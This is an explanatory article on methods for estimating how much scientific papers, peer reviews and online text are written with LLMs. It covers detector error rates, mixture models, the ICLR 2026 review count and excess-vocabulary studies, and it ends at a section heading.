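# Estimating how much science and online writing is AI-written

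## Judging one text and measuring a whole collection

A large language model (LLM) is a program, such as ChatGPT, that generates and rewrites text. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and scientists, peer reviewers, students and journalists soon began to use it in their writing, with or without saying so. Researchers have since tried to measure how much text now comes from such programs.

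Detectors are programs that label a single text or passage as human-written or AI-written. A corpus-level estimate gives the AI share of a corpus, meaning a large collection of texts such as all the reviews for one conference, but doesn't identify which texts are AI-written. The estimate can be sound even when the labels on individual texts are unreliable, because an analyst who knows how often a detector errs can correct the total without knowing which texts it mislabeled. Analysts can also estimate this share without a detector. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used a mixture model, which treats the corpus as a blend of human and LLM text and solves for the proportions.

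### What a percentage counts

An LLM can proofread a text, rewrite sentences that a person drafted, expand a person's outline into full prose, or generate a whole text from a short request. Liang and colleagues count text as LLM-modified only if the changes go beyond spell-checking and minor edits, which excludes proofreading and groups the other three uses together. Text expanded from an outline is hard to classify, because a reviewer who notes five objections to a paper and has ChatGPT write them up has made all the judgements but chosen few of the words.

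The amount of AI editing in a text can be measured in two ways. *MixDetect* (2026), a method that scores AI editing word by word, separates the scope of the editing (how much of the text it reached) from its intensity (how strongly it changed what it reached). Multiplying the two can give the same result for a light polish of a whole essay and a complete replacement of one paragraph.

The AI share also depends on what is counted. Suppose a collection has 1,000 reviews of 20 sentences each, and an LLM wrote 100 of them entirely and two sentences in each of another 200. The AI share is then 12% of sentences, 10% of documents if only fully AI-written ones count, or 30% of documents if any AI-written sentence counts. The last measure is the most prone to error, because a detector has many chances to be wrong in a long document. If a detector checks a paper in 20 segments and wrongly flags 0.5%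 of human-written segments, independently of one another, about one human-written paper in ten will contain a flagged segment.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested whether AI editing changes style in the same way as AI generation but to a lesser degree, so that one scale could measure both. They used about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts, covering eight LLMs and five kinds of writing, and 273,420 AI-edited versions of human texts. They trained a linear classifier on 14 simple measurements of each text's style. Two measurements contributed most to the classification across models and genres: lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly the text spreads its use of words). Generated text scored higher on both, and the classifier distinguished it from human text with 92% accuracy.

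Unlike generation, editing had its largest effect on lexical density, the proportion of content words, which fell sharply but had mattered little for generation. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and generally lowered entropy, though one of the three editing models raised it. Shan and colleagues report how well the classifier separated each pair of text types as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.98 for edited against generated text but only 0.80 for edited against human text.

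The title slightly overstates the result, since editing does leave signals. The better version of EditLens, a neural model built to measure AI editing, scored 0.97 at distinguishing human text from edited text. But a method trained on fully generated text may not count edited text. Text from newer generators may also be harder to detect. The stylistic classifier was 79% accurate on text from GPT-5.4-mini.

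### Verdicts on single texts

Detectors got a bad reputation early. Weixin Liang and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". That same year, Liang and others ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that the average false positive rate (the share of human texts that a method wrongly counts as AI-written) was 61.3%, and that 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. After AI reworked the essays, the detectors were less likely to flag them, and the rate fell to 11.6%.

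Those detectors are now outdated, but some tools still have the problem. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company (Jeong's employer) between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates on the same documents ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%, so no single error rate can usefully describe detectors as a class. Human editing alone raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%.

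Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source detectors on 788,984 peer reviews, half written by people and half by five LLMs. They presented this benchmark in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* at ICLR 2026 (the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference). They set each detector's threshold on older reviews so that it would flag a chosen small percentage of human ones. At a target of 1%, the best detector, Binoculars, caught 45% of GPT-4o's reviews and 86% of Gemini's. At 0.1%, a more suitable level if an accusation depends on the result, it caught 17% of GPT-4o's reviews.

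Yu and colleagues also built a detector called Anchor, which has an LLM review the same paper and measures how close the suspect review is in meaning to the LLM's. They ran Anchor and Binoculars on human reviews that GPT-4o had edited to different degrees, and ran Anchor on reviews that GPT-4.1 had expanded from bullet points. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each detector flagged at the 1% setting.

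| What the LLM did | Anchor | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum editing | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Moderate editing | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Extensive editing | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Maximum editing | 82.3 | 26.4 |
| Expansion of a human's bullet points | 18.6 | – |
| Full generation (GPT-4o) | 88.8 | 45.2 |

An LLM wrote every sentence of the reviews in the bullet-point row, yet Anchor did not flag four in five of them, presumably because it compares content and the points came from a human reviewer. A detector that looks at wording might well flag them.

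Commercial detectors, which Yu and colleagues did not test, have a much better record. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and counterparts written by four LLMs. At the middle threshold, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%, while an old open-source detector flagged 95%. Pangram missed between 1% and 3% of the AI passages, depending on which LLM wrote them. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflict of interest and expect such results to change as models and detectors do.

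Detectors have so far remained accurate on plain AI text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, repeated the test with the June 2026 versions of three detectors. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages as AI-written, and that none of the three detectors missed more than 0.7% of ordinary AI text, though they did worse when the LLM imitated a particular author. Even with no false alarms in 495 passages, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%.

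Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked readers to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an LLM. Half were by LLMs. The majority vote of five readers who often wrote with LLMs was right on all but one article, about as accurate as Pangram. Readers who did not write with LLMs did little better than chance but were still confident. The majority vote matters because some of the five experts were much less accurate individually. One caught only 59% of the AI articles, and another mistook 12% of the human articles for AI writing.

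All three of these favourable tests compare wholly human text with wholly generated text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, also tested human text reworked by an LLM. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of their original scientific abstracts from 2013–15. After an LLM reworked the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of those abstracts and 80% of abstracts from 2023–25. When the LLM wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged 97%. Karr and colleagues call the reworking "light", but their prompt asked for rewriting and not just for corrected grammar. Still, a flag from a good detector is strong evidence that an LLM contributed to the wording and weak evidence of how much it contributed. A flag is therefore unsafe as a verdict on a person whose institution permits editing and forbids ghostwriting.

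### From flags to a share

Suppose an LLM wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 texts in a corpus, and a detector catches 90% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It flags 900 AI texts and 180 of the 9,000 human texts. One in six flagged texts is therefore human, so a flag alone is a poor basis for accusing anyone of using an LLM.

The share is easy to recover. Write *s* for the true AI share, *h* for the hit rate and *p* for the false positive rate. The flagged share *f* consists of correct and false flags:

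*f* = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

and therefore

*s* = (*f* − *p*) / (*h* − *p*).

Here that gives (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.10, the right answer. Chance variation in the detector's errors shifts the result by about a third of a percentage point in a corpus of this size, and by a tenth as much in a corpus of a million texts.

A larger sample does not correct the error caused by a wrong value of *p*. If the detector actually flags 5% of human texts, it raises 1,350 flags, and an analyst who still assumes 2% will report (0.135 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 13%. With a million texts, the estimate would be more precise but still about 13%. The error matters most when the true share is small. At a true share of 1%, the estimate would be 4.4%.

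A detector's error rates on one kind of text are a poor guide to its error rates on another. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) found considerable false positives on real social media text, with liberal political posts flagged more often than conservative ones. The usual safeguard is a placebo test, which runs the detector on the same kind of text from before ChatGPT, when the true share of AI writing was close to zero. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this for university applications. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled the old essays "AI", but false positives were much more common when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use. No such test exists for the hit rate, because nobody knows which recent applicants used an LLM.

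The formula also assumes that there are only two kinds of text. At the rates that Karr and colleagues found for Pangram on the older abstracts, Pangram would flag 20% of a corpus if an LLM had generated 21% of the abstracts and rewritten none, or if it had rewritten 31% and generated none. More data would not help distinguish these cases, because both produce the same flagged share.

In FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026), Patrick Traynor of the University of Florida calls the current tools "not reliable or robust enough to use to measure the problem". His group showed that a simple change to the LLM left commercial detectors nearly useless. That is a serious objection to using them to police individuals. For a whole corpus, though, it mostly means that the count is too low, because some writers evade detection.

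### The ICLR 2026 count

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that an LLM had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan the whole conference, and Pangram's chief executive replied the next day, Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* (*Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, 2025). Pangram ran its EditLens model on about 75,800 reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, fell into the top category of a five-step scale, "fully AI-generated", and that over half showed some AI involvement. These figures count whole reviews, whereas for the submitted papers Pangram counted segments within each text, and 9% of papers were more than half AI by that measure.

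Pangram sells detection, and Emi's report ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt it, so the error rates need a close look. The company ran a placebo test on over 10,000 ICLR reviews from 2022. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, EditLens put none of them in the top category and labeled 12 as AI-edited. With none in 10,000, the false positive rate for the top category is probably no more than 0.03%, or about 18 false labels among the 60,000 remaining reviews of 2026. Reviewers' own style may have changed since 2022, so the rate could be higher now. But even a false positive rate of 5%, far above what the test found, would leave a share of about 17%, so false alarms on purely human reviews cannot explain the result.

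The claim that these reviews were fully AI-generated is much less secure. Reviews from 2022 contain no AI text, so they can't be used to measure how often EditLens mistakes a heavily AI-edited review, or one expanded from notes, for a generated one. Shan and colleagues tested two research versions of EditLens on this distinction. Both did worse at telling edited text from generated text (AUCs of 0.71 and 0.85) than at telling human text from generated text (0.97 and 1.00). If a quarter of the 15,899 reviews were reviewers' own notes written up by an LLM, the share of fully generated reviews would drop to 16%, but the share with some AI involvement would not change.

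Emi argues that the LLM supplied the opinions as well as the wording. Reviews with more AI-written text gave higher scores on average, roughly 4.4 against 4.1, and the averages should match if reviewers had only used an LLM to phrase their own views. The gap is suggestive, but it could also arise if hurried reviewers are both more lenient and more likely to use an LLM.

The day after Pangram's report, ICLR (2025) restated that reviewers may use LLMs if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output. The organisers then ran two detectors of their own on every review. In a later retrospective, ICLR called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect". It said it had passed on only the reviews that both detectors flagged as entirely LLM-generated, and had left the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, to judge their quality.

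## Peer reviews and papers: the Stanford mixture model

Pangram classified ICLR reviews one by one and counted the results. In 2024 Liang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, had already estimated the LLM share of reviews at ICLR and three other AI conferences from how often certain words appear, without classifying individual reviews. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, the first round after ChatGPT's release, a sentence was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable", 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

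### How the estimate works

The method needs reference texts whose origin, human or LLM, is known. Liang and colleagues used about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022 as the human text. To produce the LLM text, they gave GPT-4 the text of reviewed papers and reviewing instructions, and had it write reviews.

They then calculated *p*(*t*), the share of human sentences that contain the adjective *t*, and *q*(*t*), the share of LLM sentences that contain it, for every adjective. They left out technical terms, which depend on a paper's topic. *P*(*x*), the probability of a sentence *x* under human writing, is the product of *p*(*t*) for every adjective in the sentence and 1 − *p*(*t*) for every adjective not in it. *Q*(*x*), the probability under LLM writing, is the same product with *q*(*t*) in place of *p*(*t*).

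Alpha (α) is the LLM share of sentences in the corpus. A sentence picked at random is human with probability 1 − α and LLM-modified with probability α, so its overall probability is

(1 − α) × *P*(*x*) + α × *Q*(*x*).

Multiplying this over all the sentences gives the likelihood of the whole corpus for a given α. The estimate is the α that makes the likelihood largest. (In practice a computer adds logarithms, which has its maximum at the same α.)

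A one-word version shows what the calculation does. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of LLM sentences, and in 2% of the sentences under study. The likelihood is largest when the mixture predicts exactly the observed frequency:

0.01 × (1 − α) + 0.10 × α = 0.02

so α = 0.01 / 0.09, or 11%. With hundreds of adjectives, the single words would give different answers, and the best α is a compromise in which the words that separate the two kinds of text most clearly count most. The formula also treats words as independent. Two words like the one above would make a sentence a hundred times as probable under LLM writing as under human writing, which overstates the evidence if LLMs tend to use the two together.

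If the researchers had used another prompt, and the LLM's text had contained the word in only 5% of sentences, the same corpus would have given α = 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. Interpreting α as the share of LLM sentences therefore assumes that the LLM text in the corpus resembles the LLM reference text. Most of the serious objections to the method concern this assumption.

### Tests on known mixtures

Liang and colleagues tested the method on known mixtures of human reviews from before ChatGPT and LLM reviews, with LLM shares from 0% to 25%. On ICLR 2023 reviews, the method estimated 1.6% when the true share was zero, 10.5% when it was 10% and 23.3% when it was 25%. They also tested it on reviews from two conferences that had supplied no reference text, NeurIPS (a large machine learning conference) and CoRL (on robot learning). The error never exceeded 2.4 percentage points.

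Counting the sentences that detectors flagged was much less accurate. The best detector, a classifier the team had trained on the same reference text, flagged 18.8% of sentences at ICLR and 13.8% at NeurIPS when the true share was 25%. This comparison is a little unfair, because the team didn't correct the raw counts for LLM text the classifier missed. At ICLR, the flagged share rises almost in a straight line with the true share, so a correction would have removed most of the error. But the same correction would give only about 18% at NeurIPS, because the classifier missed more LLM text there.

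Two further tests help show what α counts. In the first, ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar in human reviews, and this light proofreading raised the estimates by less than one percentage point, for example from 1.5% to 2.2% at ICLR. In the second, an LLM reduced human reviews to outlines and then expanded the outlines into full reviews. When these made up 25% of the test reviews, the method estimated 22.7% for ICLR and about 20.5% for the other two conferences. It therefore counts a review that an LLM wrote from a reviewer's own notes almost as fully as one that an LLM generated from the paper. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe that many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews.

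### Results for peer reviews

The table gives the estimated percentage of LLM-modified sentences. The first two columns of numbers are the main results, and the others are estimates made with another class of words or with reference text from GPT-3.5, an older model. No earlier reviews were available for EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | After, adverbs | After, verbs | After, nouns | After, GPT-3.5 reference text |
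|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| NeurIPS | 1.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 13.7 |
| CoRL | 2.4 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| EMNLP | – | 16.9 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 24.0 |

The "before" column is a placebo test, and it shows a false positive rate of about 2%. The team built a separate model for 15 Nature portfolio journals, where its estimate rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, an increase within the method's error.

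Every version of the estimate shows a clear rise at the conferences, but the level is much less certain than the published margins suggest. For EMNLP the margin is ±0.5 points, yet the estimate ranges from 11.7% to 25.5% depending on the choice of words and reference model. The margin covers only chance variation from the limited number of sentences. Some of the spread comes from different false positive rates. With GPT-3.5 reference text, for example, the estimate for ICLR 2023 was already 3.6%. Subtracting each version's own baseline leaves a rise at ICLR of about 8 to 13 points. Liang and colleagues describe their results as robust to the use of GPT-3.5, which is fair for the trend but overstates how certain the level is.

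These are shares of sentences, so the 10.6% is not directly comparable with Pangram's count of whole reviews at ICLR 2026.

The estimates also differ between groups of reviews. At ICLR 2024, α was 11.3% for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% where the reviewer never replied in the discussion with the paper's authors, and 3.6% where the reviewer replied at least four times. Reviews whose writers reported low confidence had a higher α than those whose writers were confident (13.2% against 10.7%), though at EMNLP and CoRL that difference was within the margin of error. Reviews that contained "et al.", a sign of a citation, had about half the α of those that did not.

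The data do not show that LLM use makes reviewers less engaged, or that lack of time leads them to use ChatGPT. People who take on too many reviews might both reply less and use an LLM more, and people who rarely cite papers might have been early users for unrelated reasons.

### Results for scientific papers

The group then studied papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 preprint published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, covered 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Most came from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before or without journal publication. The rest came from bioRxiv, a similar repository for biology, and from the 15 Nature portfolio journals.

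Papers need a different kind of reference text. An LLM can write a plausible review from a paper, but if it has to write a paper from only a title, it will invent results. The team therefore had an LLM compress a human paragraph into an outline and then expand the outline into a new paragraph. The two versions have nearly the same content, so differences in vocabulary should reflect the writer. The procedure also resembles one way scientists may use ChatGPT. The team fitted a separate model for each main field, using human text from 2020 and the full vocabulary instead of only adjectives. On mixtures made from 2022 papers, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points.

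For abstracts, the estimated shares of LLM-modified sentences were as follows.

| Field or source | November 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% |

Estimates from introductions were somewhat lower in computer science (19.6%) and mathematics (4.1%). Within computer science papers, the share was higher in abstracts, introductions and conclusions than in the sections on methods and experiments, so an estimate from abstracts probably overstates the share for whole papers. The team read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed using an LLM in the writing.

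As with the reviews, α varied with features of the papers. It was 22.9% for abstracts whose first authors had posted at least three preprints in the previous year, and 20.0% for those by less prolific first authors. It was 23.0% for abstracts that closely resembled another paper's abstract, and 18.7% for the rest. This second difference may arise because LLM use makes papers more alike, or because researchers in crowded fields use LLMs to publish faster. The team found some evidence for the first explanation, since papers with high and low estimated use were about equally similar to papers from 2022, but the high-use papers were more similar to others from 2023.

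### How much the reference text matters

Other researchers soon got a much higher estimate from similar data. Using one million arXiv abstracts from May 2018 to January 2024, Geng and Trotta (2024) estimated the LLM share in computer science at about 35% in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*. The Stanford group's estimate for computer science preprints in early 2024 was 17%, according to *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024).

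Geng and Trotta use a similar method. They had GPT-3.5 process 20,000 older abstracts with the prompt "revise the following sentences" and measured how much each word's frequency changed. In an earlier trial on computer science abstracts, the frequency of "significant" doubled and that of "is" fell by 14%. If revision cuts a word's frequency by 14%, a 7% fall in real abstracts suggests that half of them were AI-revised. A regression combines the evidence from many words, including those that became less common.

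The gap between 35% and 17% most likely comes from the reference text. An LLM asked to revise sentences keeps much of the author's wording, while one asked to expand an outline replaces most of it. When the LLM reference text is closer to human text, a larger share of it is needed to explain the same change in the corpus, just as 11% became 25% in the one-word example. Geng and Trotta saw this effect in their own tests, where most estimates came out too high when they mixed in abstracts that GPT-3.5 had produced from a more specific prompt. The two methods also use different words, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

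The two numbers measure different things, so both can be right. Geng and Trotta call theirs an "impact", meaning that word frequencies had moved 35% of the way they would have moved if GPT-3.5 had revised every abstract. They point out that it could exceed 100% if authors used prompts that change the text more than Geng and Trotta's did. The figure doesn't estimate how many authors used ChatGPT, and Geng and Trotta say that questionnaires would suit that question better. They add that authors may pick up the style of LLM text they have read, which would raise any estimate of this kind.

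### Placebo tests by field, country and type of paper

A low false positive rate for a whole corpus can hide high rates in parts of it. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, checked for this with a placebo test on journal abstracts from 2021, which they divided into 234 combinations of country group and field. To produce the LLM reference text, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite abstracts from 2020 through an outline. With a single model for all groups, the estimates averaged 4.4%, but they ranged from below 1% in mathematics and physics to 17% in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education. By country, they were around 9% for the United States and at most about 1% for Russia.

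Using a separate model for each combination left the average about the same but cut the standard deviation across groups from 5.2 points to 1.6. Compared with the separate models, the single model's 2025 estimates overstated AI use most in the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. This is the reverse of the early detectors' bias against non-native writers.

This matters less for the Stanford group's headline figures than for comparisons within a field. Liang and colleagues fitted a model for each main field, and their placebo estimates for November 2022 were between 2.4% and 3.4%, too low to explain a figure of 22.5%. Within biology, the group found higher α in preprints from China and continental Europe than in those from North America and Britain. If Wu and Yao's pattern holds there, the true gap is larger than the estimate. Comparisons between late and early peer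 reviews would need the same check, since hurried reviewers may have chosen different adjectives long before ChatGPT.

The mixture model's false positive rate also depends on the type of paper. In October 2025 arXiv announced that it would stop accepting unpublished review articles and position papers in computer science, citing a flood of LLM-generated ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that claim with both the mixture model and Pangram. On titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022, the mixture model gave false positive rates of 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for review papers. Pangram had no false positives. The mixture model's rate may be higher for reviews because researchers have always liked to call them "comprehensive", which is on the Stanford group's list of adjectives that LLMs overuse.

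Elazar and Antoniak corrected the mixture estimates for these errors and compared them with Pangram's uncorrected counts.

| Computer science papers | Mixture model, 2023 | Mixture model, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods show a steep rise and a higher share among review papers. They disagree about the levels, and the disagreement changes direction: Pangram gave the lower figures in 2023 and the higher ones in 2025. Newer LLMs may use fewer of the words that gave away the older ones, in which case a mixture model with old reference text would fall behind. Pangram also judges each abstract as a unit, so it may count a partly rewritten abstract in full. And an AI-written abstract does not imply an AI-written paper. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the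 full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged 57.9% of them. (Pangram gave them free credits for the work.)

Liang and colleagues anticipated several of these objections in the 2025 article. They concede that the method detects statistical patterns rather than LLM use directly, that changes in style or in who writes papers could affect it, and that it overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones. They reply that the trend survives, with a rise of 19 points in computer science abstracts after subtracting false positives. They also note that the 2022 estimates stayed low although many of those papers had multilingual authors. This is a good defence of the rise, but the level remains unsettled because subtracting false positives does not correct for differences between the LLM reference text and what authors actually produce with LLMs.

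### Using the method on single abstracts

A corpus estimate works because chance errors average out over thousands of sentences, but an abstract has only a handful. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (Koshiba and Ida-Kimura, 2026) applied the mixture model to individual abstracts of Japanese research grants as a check on its main method, a trained classifier. The average α was 0.149 for human-written abstracts and 0.888 for LLM-written ones, where a perfect method would give 0 and 1.

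These figures are a reason not to label single texts this way. Among grants from the 2022 fiscal year, whose abstracts predate ChatGPT, 13.7% scored 0.5 or more, while the classifier flagged 0.7%. An estimate for one abstract cannot fall below zero, so chance errors on human text can only raise it, and averaging the estimates afterwards does not cancel those errors. A corpus estimate pools the sentences first, so these figures do not mean that it would also be wrong by 15 points.

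Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, nevertheless based an influential result on labels for single abstracts. They wanted to know whether scientists who adopt LLMs write more papers, which a corpus estimate cannot show. Using GPT-3.5 rewrites as reference text, they calculated α for each abstract on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN (a repository for social science) and labeled a paper LLM-assisted if α exceeded 0.1. They treated the date of an author's first such paper as the date of adoption. After adoption, authors' output rose relative to that of non-adopters by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

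Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for the threshold. They defend 0.1 partly because above roughly that α, abstracts from 2023 onwards are more common than abstracts from 2022. This is a sensible threshold, but it means that an abstract just above it is hardly more likely to be LLM-assisted than an average one.

Errors in the labels could also inflate the result. Someone who posts ten papers has more chances of a false label than someone who posts two, so the group that never received a label will contain too many people who posted little. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity. They report that the association stayed positive with other thresholds and detection methods, although its size changed. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than the percentages.

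## Word counts in scientific papers: from "delve" to the 2026 estimates

Researchers can estimate LLM use from word counts without the LLM-generated reference text that the mixture model requires. They choose a word that LLMs use more often than people did before ChatGPT (a marker word), project how often it would have appeared without LLMs, and attribute the excess to LLMs. "Delve" became the best-known marker word in early 2024, after researchers and social media users noticed how often it appeared in scientific abstracts.

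Andrew Gray, of University College London's library services, made one of the first such counts and found signs of LLM phrasing in 1.15% to 1.63% of papers from 2023. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) estimated about 12% for 2024. This later study searched the full text of articles in all fields for at least two of eight words, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "noteworthy". Before ChatGPT, the share of articles that met this test never grew by more than 11.5% in a year. Growth at that rate in both 2023 and 2024 would have led to about 850,000 such articles in 2024, but there were 1.58 million. The same calculation for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no reason to expect LLMs to favour, gave a surplus of only 0.6% of papers, so a change in how the database indexes full texts cannot explain the result.

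### Why LLMs overuse certain words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that spiked in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. These words were far rarer in likely training material, such as Wikipedia, news and older abstracts, than in ChatGPT's output, so ChatGPT was probably not just reproducing its training data. One popular theory traced "delve" to Nigerian English, which some of the workers who rate chatbot answers reportedly speak. Juzek and Ward found no support for this theory in samples of regional varieties of English, though the samples were small.

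The ratings themselves are a more plausible cause. After the initial training, developers have people compare answers and then train the model towards the preferred ones. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this stage, and found that "underscore" rose from 4 to 125 occurrences per million words. In a separate experiment, participants, mostly in Africa, compared pairs of abstracts and chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Training on many comparisons could amplify this slight preference. The experiment left out "delve" because readers had become wary of it. Human feedback is therefore a plausible but unproven cause, especially as the two Llama versions also differ in other ways.

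A preference for a word that comes from training can disappear with the next model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than earlier GPT models did, so a count that relies on a few well-known words will soon be out of date.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

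*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, replaced the hand-picked words with a systematic search. The team took 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They estimated a word's expected frequency in 2024 by extending its growth between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. For example, a word in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022 would have an expected frequency of 1.3% in 2024. If a word had been declining, they used its 2022 frequency instead, which makes its excess over the expected frequency smaller.

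"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. For common words, the frequency gap (observed minus expected frequency) is more informative than the ratio. "Potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points, so if the expected frequency is right and LLMs caused the gap, they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts.

The pandemic also changed what scientists wrote. In 2021, 190 words showed a clear excess, nearly all of them content words, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 454 words did, and 379 of those were style words, mostly verbs. Four COVID words together had a gap of 6.9 points at the pandemic's peak.

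To raise the lower bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare style words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The sets share no words, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of words. However, the two estimates are not fully independent, because both use the same abstracts and the same projection rule.

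The average, 13.5%, is a lower bound on the share of abstracts that went through an LLM, because the gap doesn't include LLM-processed abstracts that have no marker words or would have had one anyway. Kobak and colleagues suspect that true use was closer to the highest bounds they found in subgroups, such as 41% for computational papers from China. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, a 2026 study of engineering abstracts, used the same kind of calculation and found 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025.

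### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, took the method further and applied it to the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers. Write *q* for the observed frequency of a marker word, *p* for its expected frequency in human writing, and *L* for its frequency in LLM-assisted texts. The formula that corrects a detector's flagged share works here too, with the marker word as the detector. It gives β, the share of texts written with some help from an LLM:

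β = (*q* − *p*) / (*L* − *p*).

Nobody can observe *L*, but it cannot be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

β ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, 17 points more than the expected 33%. The new formula divides that gap by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, which gives an estimate of at least 25% (0.17 / 0.67). Only 50% of abstracts actually lacked the word, about a quarter fewer than expected.

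With a large set of words, nearly every LLM-assisted text should contain at least one, so *L* is close to 1 and the bound is close to β. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, discarded bounds with a standard error above 2.5 points, and used the highest remaining bound as their estimate. They chose the highest because every bound lies at or below the true value, so the highest is the nearest. It could still be too low. For example, if 92% of human papers and 98% of LLM-assisted ones contain a marker word, and 96% of all papers do, the true share is 67% but the bound is 50%.

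The table gives their estimates as percentages of texts with some LLM assistance. Each passage is a random 255-word extract, so that long and short sections can be compared fairly.

| Text | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 52 | 77 | 89 |
| Abstract | 31 | 53 | 68 |
| Passage from the Discussion | 35 | 57 | 68 |
| Passage from the Methods | 14 | 28 | 32 |
| Passage from anywhere in the paper | 21 | 36 | 40 |

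The 89% is the share of papers with LLM assistance anywhere in the main text. The 40% in the last row is a better guide to how much biomedical prose LLMs write, though it includes passages that an LLM only edited.

### Errors in the expected frequency

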